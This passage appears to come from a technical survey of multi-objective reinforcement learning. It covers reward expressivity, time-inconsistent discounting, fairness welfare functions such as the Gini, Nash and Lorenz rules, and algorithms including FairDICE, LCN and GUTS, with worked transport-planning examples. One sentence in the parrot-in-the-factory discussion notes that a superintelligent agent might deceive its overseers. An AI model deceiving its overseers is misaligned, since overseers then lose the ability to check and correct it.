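Skalse and Abate prove a more general result about preferences that depend on average returns. A Markov reward can reproduce the ranking of all policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of those returns. It can't reproduce a ranking by the lowest objective, by strict priorities, by the number of targets met, or by one objective subject to a limit on another. The exceptions are trivial, such as when the same objective is always the lowest.

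However, they also show that every deterministic stationary policy is optimal under some Markov reward. Someone who already knows which policy they want can reward the agent for following it. Skalse and Abate think this result is too weak because agents rarely find the optimal policy in complex problems, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training is likely to produce.

Sometimes no single Markov reward can make all the acceptable policies optimal and no others. Suppose a guard walks back and forth between two doors, and the owner will accept any routine that checks exactly one of them. If checking only the first door is optimal, checking it must earn at least as much as skipping it, and checking the second must earn no more than skipping it. If checking only the second door is also optimal, the reverse must hold too. Checking and skipping must then earn the same at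 each door, so checking both doors and checking neither are also optimal.

Precup and Singh, two of Silver's co-authors, also co-wrote *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which introduced a problem of this form. Miura solves it in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) by using two rewards and setting a minimum discounted total for each. Every check earns (1, −1), and the minimums are 2 and −8, so the first total must be between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, the first total is 0 for checking neither door, 4.7 or 5.3 for checking one, and 10 for checking both. Only the routines that check exactly one door meet both minimums.

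Miura proves that this approach can separate any finite sets of acceptable and unacceptable deterministic policies, as long as no policy in one set behaves identically to a policy in the other. The approach may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies.

In the guard's case, the limits matter more than the vector. The second reward is the first with its sign reversed, so a single count of checks with a minimum of 2 and a maximum of 8 would work as well. Alternatively, the guard could remember what it did at the last door and be rewarded for doing the opposite at the next one, which would make exactly the two acceptable routines optimal.

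### Objectives on different timescales

Weighted sums also have a strong argument in their favour. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and every member satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. An authority that prefers a certain (5, 5) to a coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) rejects the indifference condition, because each district expects 5 either way.

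Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies Harsanyi's theorem to objectives with different discount factors. In his example, an agent chooses each day between play, which earns 0.5 with γ = 0.5, and work, which earns 0.3 with γ = 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
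| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But the next day it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that when objectives have different discount factors, no Markov reward built from them can both satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and keep the agent to its plans. This supports Vamplew and colleagues' remark that pain and hunger are hard to combine because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait.

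The remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before starting work scores 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work. It needs to remember only one extra number for each objective. The agent still ends up with a single reward, but it must keep the objectives separate to calculate it. Today's preferences also determine the agent's choices in the distant future, so Pitis suggests gradually reducing the influence of old preferences.

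### Strict priorities and incomparable values

Strict, or lexicographic, priorities violate continuity. Suppose a passenger puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties. A fast, safe trip is best, a slow, safe trip is next and a crash is worst. Continuity requires that some small risk of a crash make the fast trip exactly as good as the slow one, but this passenger would choose the slow trip however small the risk.

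Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that without the continuity axiom, utilities become vectors whose entries are compared in order of priority. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) extend this result to Markov decision processes and identify when a preference needs a reward with two entries. They find that optimal policies for such rewards keep many of the convenient properties of optimal policies for scalar rewards, unlike those for problems with limits on averages.

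Here a vector can clearly express something that a single number can't, but it is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Most people accept some risk of a crash whenever they drive. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, giving safety a large enough weight also produces a policy that is best under the strict priority, although the designer may not know how large the weight must be.

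Completeness is also open to doubt. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, note that some philosophers think values such as happiness and justice have no common measure. Having no preference between them is different from being indifferent, because a small improvement in either would settle the choice for an indifferent person. Pareto dominance does not require completeness. It ranks Q above S and leaves P and Q unranked until someone chooses between them. Abel and colleagues advise designers to check what each axiom excludes, but they do not reject rewards.

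### Writing the number down

A suitable reward may exist without anyone knowing what it is. For example, the reward that makes Q optimal is easy to write only after someone has found and chosen Q. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for building a reward from preferences that satisfy their axioms, but someone must first have those preferences. Vamplew and colleagues make a similar point about the squirrel. Describing its behaviour as maximising survival doesn't give an engineer a reward that would make a robot behave like a squirrel.

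Silver and colleagues suggest that people can supply the reward as they go, through ratings or spoken feedback. This suits goals that people recognise when they see them but can't define. No one has to write a formula, but the people giving feedback must still judge the trade-offs, and may do so inconsistently.

Separate rewards postpone the choice of weights, but engineers must still define each objective. Giving a poor measure of safety its own entry in the reward vector does not make it a better measure.

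### Inspecting the trade-off

Even a reward that matches its designer's preferences perfectly can be hard for other people to check. They can at least read the terms of a formula, but a reward that comes from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may have no terms to read, and the rating does not show whether the rater cared more about speed or safety.

Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle of review and adjustment, in which an overseer selects one of the agent's policies, reviews the results, and decides whether to select another policy, retrain the agent or add a missing objective.

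Vamplew and colleagues describe a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises that it is an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. Because the system estimates each objective separately, it can detect that it lacks information about which trade-off people would want, and can ask someone or shut down. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report its decision for review. The researchers concede that such oversight could fail with a superintelligent agent, which might deceive its overseers or reason in ways they can't follow.

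## Making the trade-off between efficiency and fairness explicit

In the transport example, each objective is the benefit to one district, so choosing a plan also decides how the two districts share the benefits. Plan P (9, 1) has a total of 10 but leaves District 2 with very little. Plan Q (4, 4) treats the districts equally, but its total is 8. The authority can use a *welfare function*, a utility function that scores how well and how evenly a policy serves several people or groups, to state how much total benefit it would give up for a more equal division.

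### What a fair ranking requires

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, ask a fair welfare function to meet three conditions from the economics of distributive justice:

- *Efficiency*: a plan that Pareto-dominates another scores higher, so Q must beat S (3, 3).
- *Impartiality*: the score does not change when people swap places, so P (9, 1) and R (1, 9) must tie.
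- *Equity*: the score rises when a better-off person gives some benefit to a worse-off one. Economists call this the *Pigou-Dalton principle*, after Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton.

The amount transferred, δ, must be smaller than the gap between the two people. In symbols, if vᵢ − vⱼ > δ > 0, then replacing vᵢ with vᵢ − δ and vⱼ with vⱼ + δ must raise the score. Moving 3 units from District 1 to District 2 turns P into (6, 4), which is fairer. Moving 8 units, the whole gap, turns P into R, which is just as unequal.

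The Pigou-Dalton principle applies only to transfers in which nothing is lost. Moving from P to Q takes 5 from District 1 and gives District 2 only 3, so the three conditions do not determine which plan is better, and the ranking depends on the choice of welfare function.

### The minimum, Nash welfare and the generalised Gini function

The simplest welfare function is the *minimum*, which scores a plan by its worst-off group. Researchers usually associate it with the philosopher John Rawls. The other groups don't affect the score, so the minimum ranks (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally and fails the efficiency condition.

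*Nash welfare*, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the benefits together, all of which must be positive. Many algorithms add up the logarithms of the benefits instead, which gives the same ranking. An advantage of Nash welfare is that the groups don't need a common unit. Counting District 1's benefit in units a tenth the size multiplies every plan's score by ten, so the ranking doesn't change.

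The *generalised Gini function* sorts the benefits from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight:

G(**v**) = w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + …, where w₁ > w₂ > … > 0

Here v₍₁₎ is the lowest benefit, v₍₂₎ the next lowest, and so on. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, Q scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4, while P scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6. R also scores 2.6, because the larger weight goes to whichever district has less, whereas in an ordinary weighted sum each weight is fixed to a particular district.

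| Plan | Total | Minimum | Nash welfare | Gini (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (9, 1) | 10 | 1 | 9 | 2.6 |
| Q (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| R (1, 9) | 10 | 1 | 9 | 2.6 |
| S (3, 3) | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

All three welfare functions rank Q highest. The minimum and the Gini function rank S above P, while Nash welfare ranks them equally.

The Gini function meets all three conditions, and changing its weights produces several familiar rules. Equal weights give the total, and putting all the weight on the lowest benefit gives the minimum. If each weight is vastly larger than the next, the function ranks outcomes by the benefit to the worst-off group and breaks ties using the next worst-off.

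### Learning one fair policy

In 2020, Umer Siddique, Paul Weng and Matthieu Zimmer adapted three standard neural algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, to maximise the Gini function of the average returns. Zimeng Fan and colleagues published a version of Q-learning for Nash welfare in 2023. Their algorithm scores each run and then averages the scores (ESR), while Siddique, Weng and Zimmer average the returns and then score the average (SER). A policy's ESR score is never higher than its SER score under the Gini function, but it can be when Nash welfare is computed as a product. For example, a policy that yields (1, 1) or (9, 9) with equal probability has a Nash welfare score of 41 under ESR and 25 under SER.

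These methods learn by acting in the environment. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, learn a fair policy from recorded data instead. They apply a function u to each group's average return and add up the results:

u(x) = x^(1 − α)/(1 − α), or log x when α = 1

The parameter α sets how much the function favours those with less. At α = 0 the function is the total return, at α = 1 it ranks policies by Nash welfare, and as α grows its ranking approaches a ranking by the minimum return.

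FairDICE optimises the share of discounted time spent on each action in each state, which determines the average returns. It also penalises policies that depart from the recorded data, because its estimates are unreliable where there are few examples. FairDICE learns a weight for each objective, so the user does not supply them. Each weight equals the slope of u at that objective's return. For Nash welfare, the slope is 1 divided by the return, so an objective with half the return of another gets twice the weight.

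Kim and colleagues use a small example to show why ordinary weighted sums are not enough. One action earns (1, 4) and another earns (3, 1). The policy with the highest Nash welfare takes the first action with probability 7/12, for an average of about (1.83, 2.75). The corresponding weights are about 0.545 and 0.364. With those weights, both actions and every mixture of them score exactly 2, the same kind of tie that P and R have at equal weights.

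The penalty for departing from the data breaks this tie, much as CAPQL's bonus for randomness does. Kim and colleagues prove that with the penalty, a weighted sum with the right fixed weights produces the same policy as FairDICE. An engineer could therefore search for those weights by trial and error, but would have to train a policy for each attempt.

FairDICE was tested on a grid of four rooms with three goals, each with its own objective. The data came from 300 runs of an agent that moved at random. Fairness was measured with Jain's index, which is 1 when all three returns are equal and 1/3 when one objective gets all of the return.

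| Policy | Total return | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy that produced the data | 0.024 | 0.710 |
| FairDICE, maximising the total | 0.086 | 0.500 |
| FairDICE, maximising Nash welfare | 0.082 | 0.996 |

The policy that maximised the total return favoured the nearest goal. The Nash policy's total return was about 5% lower, but its three returns were almost equal. This loss would probably be larger if one goal were much harder to reach than the others.

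On five simulated robots with two objectives each, FairDICE matched or beat the Nash welfare of three earlier offline methods, even when the researchers picked the best of 30 weightings for each earlier method. The objectives included speed and energy efficiency, so these tests show that FairDICE optimises well but reveal little about fairness between people.

### Fairness within each run

FairDICE evaluates average returns, so a policy that serves only one group per run could still get a perfect score. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return* that this standard is often wrong. For example, if several vehicles deliver a limited supply of goods to different types of household, each type should get its share on every delivery round.

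A longer version of their paper gives an example with two actions, each of which has two equally likely outcomes:

| Action | Outcomes | Average | Nash welfare of the average (SER) | Average Nash welfare (ESR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (5, 2) or (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 12 | 11 |
| Second | (8, 0) or (1, 7) | (4.5, 3.5) | 15.75 | 3.5 |

The second action scores higher under SER, although it leaves one group with nothing half the time, while the first scores higher under ESR. But the second action is better for both groups on average, so insisting on fairness in each run may mean choosing a policy whose average returns are Pareto-dominated. Chouaki and colleagues accept this, and recommend a form of dominance that compares the whole range of possible outcomes instead of the averages.

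Letting the agent observe its accrued reward does not solve the problem if the criterion is still SER. Suppose the second group has already received 4 and the first group nothing. The agent can give the first group 4 for certain, ending the run at (4, 4), or take an even gamble between ending at (0, 8) and (8, 1). The gamble averages (4, 4.5), whose product is 18, so it ranks above the certain outcome under SER, whose product is 16. Under ESR, the gamble scores only 4, the average of the products 0 and 8.

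Their algorithm trains each vehicle separately with EUPG, the policy-gradient method for ESR. In one task, two vehicles served two types of household, and in another, three vehicles served three types. For each type, the researchers divided the share of households served by the share served under the fairest possible plan, and used the lowest ratio as the fairness score.

In the two-vehicle task, the new algorithm, a single controller that ran both vehicles, and a method that assigned each vehicle one type of household all had median scores of around 90%. The new algorithm finished in under 300 steps, compared with about 350 for the single controller and 400 for the method with assigned types. In the three-vehicle task, a version in which each vehicle tracked only its own deliveries was just as fair and took about 180 steps instead of 380.

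The experiments therefore show a gain in speed but not in fairness. They also did not include an algorithm that optimises SER, so the case for ESR depends on the worked examples. Those examples are convincing when people need their share in every run, but less so when they can wait for the next one.

### Lorenz dominance

Using a welfare function requires choosing its exact form in advance. In 2013, Patrice Perny, Paul Weng, Judy Goldsmith and Josiah Hanna applied a less demanding rule, *Lorenz dominance*, to multi-objective decision problems. Economists had used it to compare income distributions.

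Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, define it in two steps. The planner first sorts the benefits from lowest to highest and computes running totals, which form the *Lorenz vector*:

L(**v**) = (v₍₁₎, v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎, …, v₍₁₎ + … + v₍d₎)

One plan Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's. With two districts, this means the first plan does at least as well for the worse-off district and in total, and better on at least one of the two. The *Lorenz front* is the set of plans that no other plan Lorenz-dominates.

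Suppose the transport authority adds a fifth plan, T, which gives District 1 nothing and District 2 a benefit of 10.

| Plan | Lorenz vector | On the Pareto front? | On the Lorenz front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (9, 1) | (1, 10) | Yes | Yes |
| Q (4, 4) | (4, 8) | Yes | Yes |
| R (1, 9) | (1, 10) | Yes | Yes |
| S (3, 3) | (3, 6) | No | No |
| T (0, 10) | (0, 10) | Yes | No |

T is on the Pareto front because no other plan gives District 2 as much. But moving one unit from District 2 to District 1 turns T into R, so R is fairer by the Pigou-Dalton principle. Impartiality ranks P and R equally, so P is also fairer than T, and both plans Lorenz-dominate T.

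P is very unequal, but it stays on the Lorenz front because its total is higher than Q's. Lorenz dominance removes an unequal plan only if another plan has at least as high a total. Michailidis and his co-authors acknowledge this limit with a similar pair, (8, 0) and (3, 4), neither of which dominates the other.

A plan that Lorenz-dominates another also has a higher Gini score for any decreasing positive weights, so the authority can discard T before choosing the weights. With two districts, the Gini score is (w₁ − w₂) times the first entry of the Lorenz vector plus w₂ times the second, and both coefficients are positive. For P, this gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.6, as before.

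The Lorenz front is often much smaller than the Pareto front. Michailidis and colleagues repeat an example from the 2013 paper in which every extra decision doubles the number of Pareto-optimal results. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions, worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and each time gives the whole benefit to one of two groups. The two groups' benefits add up to 1,023 in each of the 1,024 possible results, so all the results are on the Pareto front. Only (511, 512) and (512, 511) are on the Lorenz front. In other problems, the Lorenz front can also grow exponentially.

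### Adjusting how strict the rule is

For people who find Lorenz dominance too strict, Michailidis and colleagues introduce *λ-Lorenz dominance*. It compares plans by a blend of their sorted benefits, σ(**v**), and their Lorenz vectors:

λσ(**v**) + (1 − λ)L(**v**), with λ between 0 and 1

Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary Lorenz dominance. Raising λ provably never removes a plan from the front and may add some.

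The blend is (1, 10 − λ) for P and (0, 10) for T. P dominates T only at λ = 0, so any higher setting puts T back on the front. A plan worth (0, 9.5), which has a slightly lower total, stays off the front until λ rises above 0.5. Raising λ therefore allows unequal plans onto the front even when the inequality brings no gain in the total.

Michailidis and colleagues describe λ as a way to move between Lorenz and Pareto dominance, but λ = 1 does not always give the full Pareto front because it compares the groups' values after sorting them. Neither of the plans (4, 2) and (1, 3) Pareto-dominates the other. Sorted from lowest to highest, they become (2, 4) and (1, 3), and the first now dominates the second. An authority that cares more about the second group might want (1, 3), but no value of λ will keep it, because λ controls how much inequality is acceptable and the groups count equally at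 every value.

### Lorenz Conditioned Networks

Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) take a desired return vector as input, imitate their own past runs, and favour stored runs near the Pareto front. That front can become very large when there are many groups. Michailidis and colleagues adapted PCN into Lorenz Conditioned Networks (LCN), which look only for fair policies. LCN train in the same way but use Lorenz dominance instead of Pareto dominance. The agent bases each new target on a stored return that no other stored return Lorenz-dominates. When it needs room, it first deletes the runs farthest from the current Lorenz front.

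The Lorenz front moves as the agent finds better runs, which makes training unstable. It can also include very unequal results like P. Two variants therefore measure every run's distance from a single reference point. LCN-Redist takes the run with the highest total and divides that total equally, which gives (5, 5) for the original four transport plans. LCN-Mean averages all the returns on the current front, here P, Q and R, which gives about (4.7, 4.7).

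A single reference point favours balance more strongly than Lorenz dominance does. The distance from (5, 5) is about 1.4 for Q, 2.8 for S and 5.7 for P. LCN-Redist would therefore delete P before S, even though Q dominates S and no plan dominates P.

### Planning lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam

Michailidis and colleagues tested LCN on a simulated transport problem. A city is a grid of squares, and the agent draws one new line through it, square by square. The researchers divided the squares into two to ten equal groups by average house price. Each group has its own objective, the percentage of its travel demand that the line meets.

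The grid for Xi'an has 841 squares, and its demand figures come from a month of location data from 25 million mobile phones. Amsterdam has 1,645 squares, and the researchers estimated demand there with a general formula for how people move around cities. A line could have up to 20 steps in Xi'an and 10 in Amsterdam.

They scored fairness with *Sen welfare*, after the economist Amartya Sen. It multiplies the total benefit by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same. For the transport plans, P scores 10 × 0.6 = 6 and Q scores 8 × 1 = 8. With two groups, Sen welfare is twice the Gini function with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so it also builds in a judgement about how much equality matters. The table gives normalised scores averaged over five training runs.

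| City and number of groups | PCN | LCN | LCN-Redist | LCN-Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an, 2 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Xi'an, 5 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Xi'an, 10 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Amsterdam, 2 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Amsterdam, 5 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Amsterdam, 10 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.82 |

The basic version of LCN beat PCN in both cities for every number of groups. The variants were less consistent. LCN-Mean, for example, scored 0.39 in Amsterdam with eight groups and 0.90 with nine, so a planner could not easily predict which version would work best.

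The hypervolume results in Xi'an are stronger evidence for LCN than its fairness scores, because LCN was designed for fairness and hypervolume does not reward equality. PCN scored higher with up to four groups (0.93 to LCN's 0.71 with three) but lower with more, and with ten groups it scored 0.00 to LCN's 0.46. Apparently PCN had too many policies to learn at once, since it returned more than 60 with ten groups, while LCN returned fewer than ten.

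GPI-LS, which trains on weighted sums, scored far lower than either. But every method had only 30,000 training steps, and earlier tests of GPI-LS on large problems used more than 200,000. The comparison therefore shows that LCN learns quickly, but it doesn't show whether LCN would still lead after longer training.

As expected, raising λ in Xi'an led the agent to find a wider range of lines, increased hypervolume and lowered Sen welfare. Lines from the same starting square under λ = 0 and λ = 1 went in a similar direction but could pass through quite different neighbourhoods.

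### A network that covers every Gini weighting

LCN finds fair policies without asking for weights. Siddique and colleagues instead train one network that accepts any Gini weights as input, so the user can decide after training how strongly to favour those with less. They developed three algorithms, each of which builds on the one before:

- *F-MDQ* changes Envelope, the network that covers every weighted sum, so that it picks actions by their Gini score.
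- *FN-MDQ* also gives the agent its accrued reward, so that it can favour whichever group has received less so far.
- *FNS-MDQ* also lets the agent choose actions at random.

The researchers tested the algorithms in three simulations. In the first, a conservation agency protects sea otters and the abalone they eat. In the second, an agent gathers gold, gems and stones on a grid. In the third, an online shop advertises seven products. The table gives hypervolume averaged over five training runs.

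| Method | Two species (× 10⁴) | Three resources (× 10⁵) | Seven products (× 10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 1.81 | 11.69 | 10.17 |
| GPI-LS | 2.82 | 7.33 | 10.44 |
| Envelope | 2.35 | 17.51 | 10.55 |
| F-MDQ | 2.22 | 16.92 | 10.45 |
| FN-MDQ | 2.34 | 20.38 | 10.51 |
| FNS-MDQ | 2.91 | 24.40 | 10.62 |

F-MDQ had slightly lower hypervolume than Envelope in all three tests, as one might expect from a method that gives up extreme policies. FNS-MDQ had the highest every time, but its lead was clear only on the resource grid. With seven products, the results for Envelope and the new algorithms varied between runs by about 2 units, far more than their averages differed.

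Siddique and colleagues report welfare scores only in charts. Their three new algorithms all scored higher than PCN, GPI-LS and Envelope in every test, and FNS-MDQ scored highest in the tests with two species and three resources. On the resource grid, PCN and GPI-LS distributed their gains quite evenly but collected little, so their welfare scores were low. FNS-MDQ distributed its gains less evenly there than the other two new algorithms, but it collected more.

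Users can choose weights that ask the conservation agent for more equality between species, but they can't use the weights to favour a particular species, such as otters. This is because the Gini function always gives the larger weight to whichever species is doing worse. Siddique and colleagues tested the agent with weights of (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), which it had not seen in training, and the first and last of these express the same preference.

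### Whether weighted sums can find the fair policies

Siddique and colleagues also state that for any Gini function, some policy in the convex coverage set is at least as fair as every other policy. If this were always true, a planner could find the fairest policy with weighted sums alone.

The transport example shows that the convex coverage set can leave out a deterministic policy that scores higher than any policy in the set. For the four original plans, the set consists of P and R, which each score 2.6 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Q scores 4 with the same weights, but no weighted sum of the objectives selects it.

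The claim still holds if the authority may choose between policies at random and judges them by their average results. A fair coin toss between P and R averages (5, 5), which scores 5 and beats Q. With equal weights, the coin toss ties with P and R, so it belongs to the coverage set, which the paper defines as every policy that is best for some weighting, including ties. A smaller coverage set of only P and R would also be enough, but the authority would have to mix the two itself.

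The proof doesn't specify whether policies may be stochastic, and it has a gap: the policy it uses can reverse the order it assumes. It assumes a fixed order of the districts from worse-off to better-off, which turns the Gini function into an ordinary weighted sum, and then uses the best policy for that sum. If District 2 is assumed to be worse off, the weights are 0.2 for District 1 and 0.8 for District 2, and the best plan is R, with a score of 7.4. But under R, District 1 is worse off, so R's true Gini score is 2.6. Assuming the opposite order leads to P and the same problem.

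For stochastic policies, the fairest policy is also best for some weighted sum. This follows from the *minimax theorem*, a standard result in game theory, because the average returns of stochastic policies form a convex set. The weights in the sum are an average of the Gini weights in their different orders. Here (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) average to (0.5, 0.5), and under these weights the coin toss ties with P and R.

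The coin toss is fair only on average. If the authority judges each run separately, the coin toss scores 2.6 and Q is best again. F-MDQ could still find Q in a single decision, because it compares the Gini scores of the actions directly. The algorithm can therefore return fair policies that the paper's theory does not account for.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

Critics can object that a fairness measure is itself a value judgement. An engineer who chooses a Gini function with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has decided that one unit for the worse-off district is worth as much as four units for the better-off one. Calling the result "the fair policy" could hide that decision from the people it affects, just as a weight inside a single reward could.

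The best reply is that the authority can state its judgement by publishing its weights, and residents can work out what other weights would have led to. Moving from P to Q takes 5 units from the better-off district and gives the worse-off district 3, so Q scores higher when the larger Gini weight is above 0.625. Under the function that FairDICE uses, Q scores higher when α is above 0.5. An authority that wants to postpone the decision can use Lorenz dominance, which removes T but keeps both P and Q at every value of λ.

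Varying one number does not make every value judgement explicit, however. Impartiality is also a value judgement, and residents might reject it if District 1 has ten times as many people as District 2 or much greater need. Siddique and colleagues note that some methods give chosen users priority and treat the rest equally, but someone must supply those priorities in advance.

Someone also has to decide which groups to compare. Dividing Xi'an by house price doesn't show whether a new line serves disabled passengers. The longer paper by Chouaki and colleagues cites evidence that a ride-sharing fleet with a single simple reward can discriminate against people who need more time to board, such as wheelchair users. Nash welfare would not protect them unless the designer measured their benefit separately.

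Another approach is to treat competing definitions of fairness as separate objectives. According to Michailidis and colleagues, Alexandra Cimpean and colleagues did this in 2023 with six definitions, using PCN to find the trade-offs between them. Users can then see how much of one kind of fairness they would lose by insisting on another, but they still have to choose which trade-off to accept.

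## The 2024 review by Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon and its ethical requirements

Fairness is only one of the ethical demands people make of an agent. A self-driving car should also take its passenger where they want to go, obey traffic law and avoid endangering other people, and these aims can conflict. In a paper subtitled "an ethical perspective", written for a 2024 workshop on multi-objective decision making, Deschamps and colleagues reviewed how well multi-objective methods meet such demands. The review classifies existing methods and identifies gaps in the research, but presents no new algorithm or experiment.

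### Which methods suit which problem

Deschamps and colleagues first sort the methods by utility function, random choice and number of policies, using the same grid as Hayes and colleagues.

| Utility function | Random choice allowed? | One policy (utility known) | Several policies (utility unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Makes no difference | DQN, REINFORCE | Envelope, PGMORL, PD-MORL, the network of Abels and colleagues |
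| Any increasing function | No | EUPG, MOCAC, Q-steering | Pareto Q-learning, PCN |
| Any increasing function | Yes | π-mix, S-rand | CAPQL, π-mix, S-rand |

DQN and REINFORCE are ordinary single-reward algorithms. "π-mix" is Vamplew and colleagues' method of choosing one policy at random for each run. "S-rand", a method by Wakuta, picks again at random in every state, always with the same probabilities. A hospital that rules out random treatment and has not settled its preferences would find Pareto Q-learning and PCN in the middle row on the right.

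The table omits whether the user judges averages or single runs, although the review's example of a delivery firm with two clients shows that this can determine whether a policy is acceptable. The table also classifies some algorithms imprecisely. It lists EUPG as deterministic, but EUPG's network outputs a probability for each action. It lists CAPQL as stochastic, but the review's text describes CAPQL's policies as not stochastic, which is hard to reconcile with the algorithm's bonus for randomness.

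### The car at the speed bump

The review's running example is the car that should brake for a speed bump because its passenger has a bad back. The last column shows how much each objective contributes to the scores:

| | Speed | Cost saving | Comfort | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | |
| Brake | −0.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.04 + 0.20 + 0.84 = 1 |
| Accelerate | 5 | −0.2 | −1 | 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.40 = 0 |

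If the passenger were late and put more weight on speed, keeping the ratio between the other two weights the same, the car should accelerate once the weight on speed passed about 0.24.

None of the three entries measures anyone's safety, so the scores would be the same if a child were crossing just beyond the bump. Deschamps and colleagues discuss accidents in which a car must weigh its passengers' safety against that of pedestrians, but a car with this reward vector could not detect such a conflict.

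### Three schools of ethics

Deschamps and colleagues relate reinforcement learning to three schools of moral philosophy. *Consequentialism* judges actions only by their outcomes. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, favours whatever brings the most happiness and well-being to everyone. Consequentialism fits reinforcement learning easily, because an agent that maximises future reward already ranks actions by their results.

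In *virtue ethics*, an agent is judged by whether it acts from good values, such as honour. Deschamps and colleagues suggest that each entry of the reward vector could stand for one virtue. Under *deontology*, actions are right or wrong according to principles, as in Kant's ethics. Deschamps and colleagues found methods that impose rules on a learning agent, but none that did so from a moral perspective and with several objectives.

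The link to virtue ethics is the least convincing. The review describes virtue ethics as being about motives, but a reward can only measure what an agent does. An agent that tells the truth to earn a reward for honesty is still pursuing an outcome. An engineer could reply that it is enough for the agent to behave as an honest person would, and that a separate entry for honesty in the reward vector lets other people check how much honesty each policy gives up.

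### Four requirements

The review proposes that an ethical multi-objective agent should be able to:

- serve its user, which includes helping them work out and express what they want
- adapt when preferences or society's values change
- obey norms, such as traffic law
- account for other agents, both human and artificial.

Deschamps and colleagues offer these as pointers for researchers and not as a complete list. They acknowledge that the requirements can conflict, as when a passenger wants to break the speed limit. Their second table shows which methods meet which requirements:

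| Methods | User | Change | Norms | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of Abels and colleagues; Natarajan and Tadepalli's method; Q-steering | Yes | Yes | | |
| MAEE | | | Yes | Yes |
| GUTS, MORAL, DWPI, QSOM-MORL | Yes | | | |
| Ethical embedding, TLO | | | Yes | |
| MO-MIX, Mannion and colleagues' reward shaping, Tennant and colleagues' moral rewards | | | | Yes |

None of the 13 methods meets more than two requirements, and none both serves a user and obeys norms, the combination a self-driving car needs most. Some of the review's ratings are also lenient. It counts the network of Abels and colleagues as serving the user, even though the user has to supply numerical weights and the review itself describes choosing a utility function as a burden.

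### Learning preferences by asking

People find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to give a number for each. Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018) based their algorithm GUTS on such comparisons in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function*. It works on *bandit* problems, in which an agent faces the same decision repeatedly and learns what each option yields. One of their examples is a service that tries out several ways of deploying ambulances, where response time, fuel and the drivers' stress all matter.

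GUTS represents the user's utility function with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that can fit curves of almost any shape and also records how uncertain it is. At each step:

1. The agent draws two plausible guesses at the average rewards of every option, and two plausible guesses at the utility function.
2. It pairs each guess about rewards with a guess about utility, discards dominated options, and finds the best remaining option for each pair.
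3. If the two pairs favour different options, it asks the user which of the two value vectors is better. It skips the question if one vector dominates the other, if the data do not yet show a statistically significant difference between the options, or if it asked too recently.
4. It takes the option that the first pair favours and records the reward.

As the agent learns, its guesses agree more often and it asks fewer questions.

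One test had five options. Three were worth (0.9, 0.1), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9), the same values as transport plans P, Q and R divided by ten. The simulated user's utility was proportional to the product of an option's two values. GUTS learned to choose (0.4, 0.4). An earlier algorithm that assumed utility was a weighted sum kept losing utility, because no weighted sum selects that option.

In random problems with 20 options, Roijers and colleagues varied how long the agent had to wait between questions. They compared the agent's regret, the total utility it lost, with that of a learner that knew the user's utility function from the start.

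| Minimum wait between questions | Extra regret after 500 decisions | Questions, as a share of those with no wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 100% |
| 5 decisions | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| 10 decisions | 36.0% | 25.9% |
| 20 decisions | 41.2% | 14.6% |

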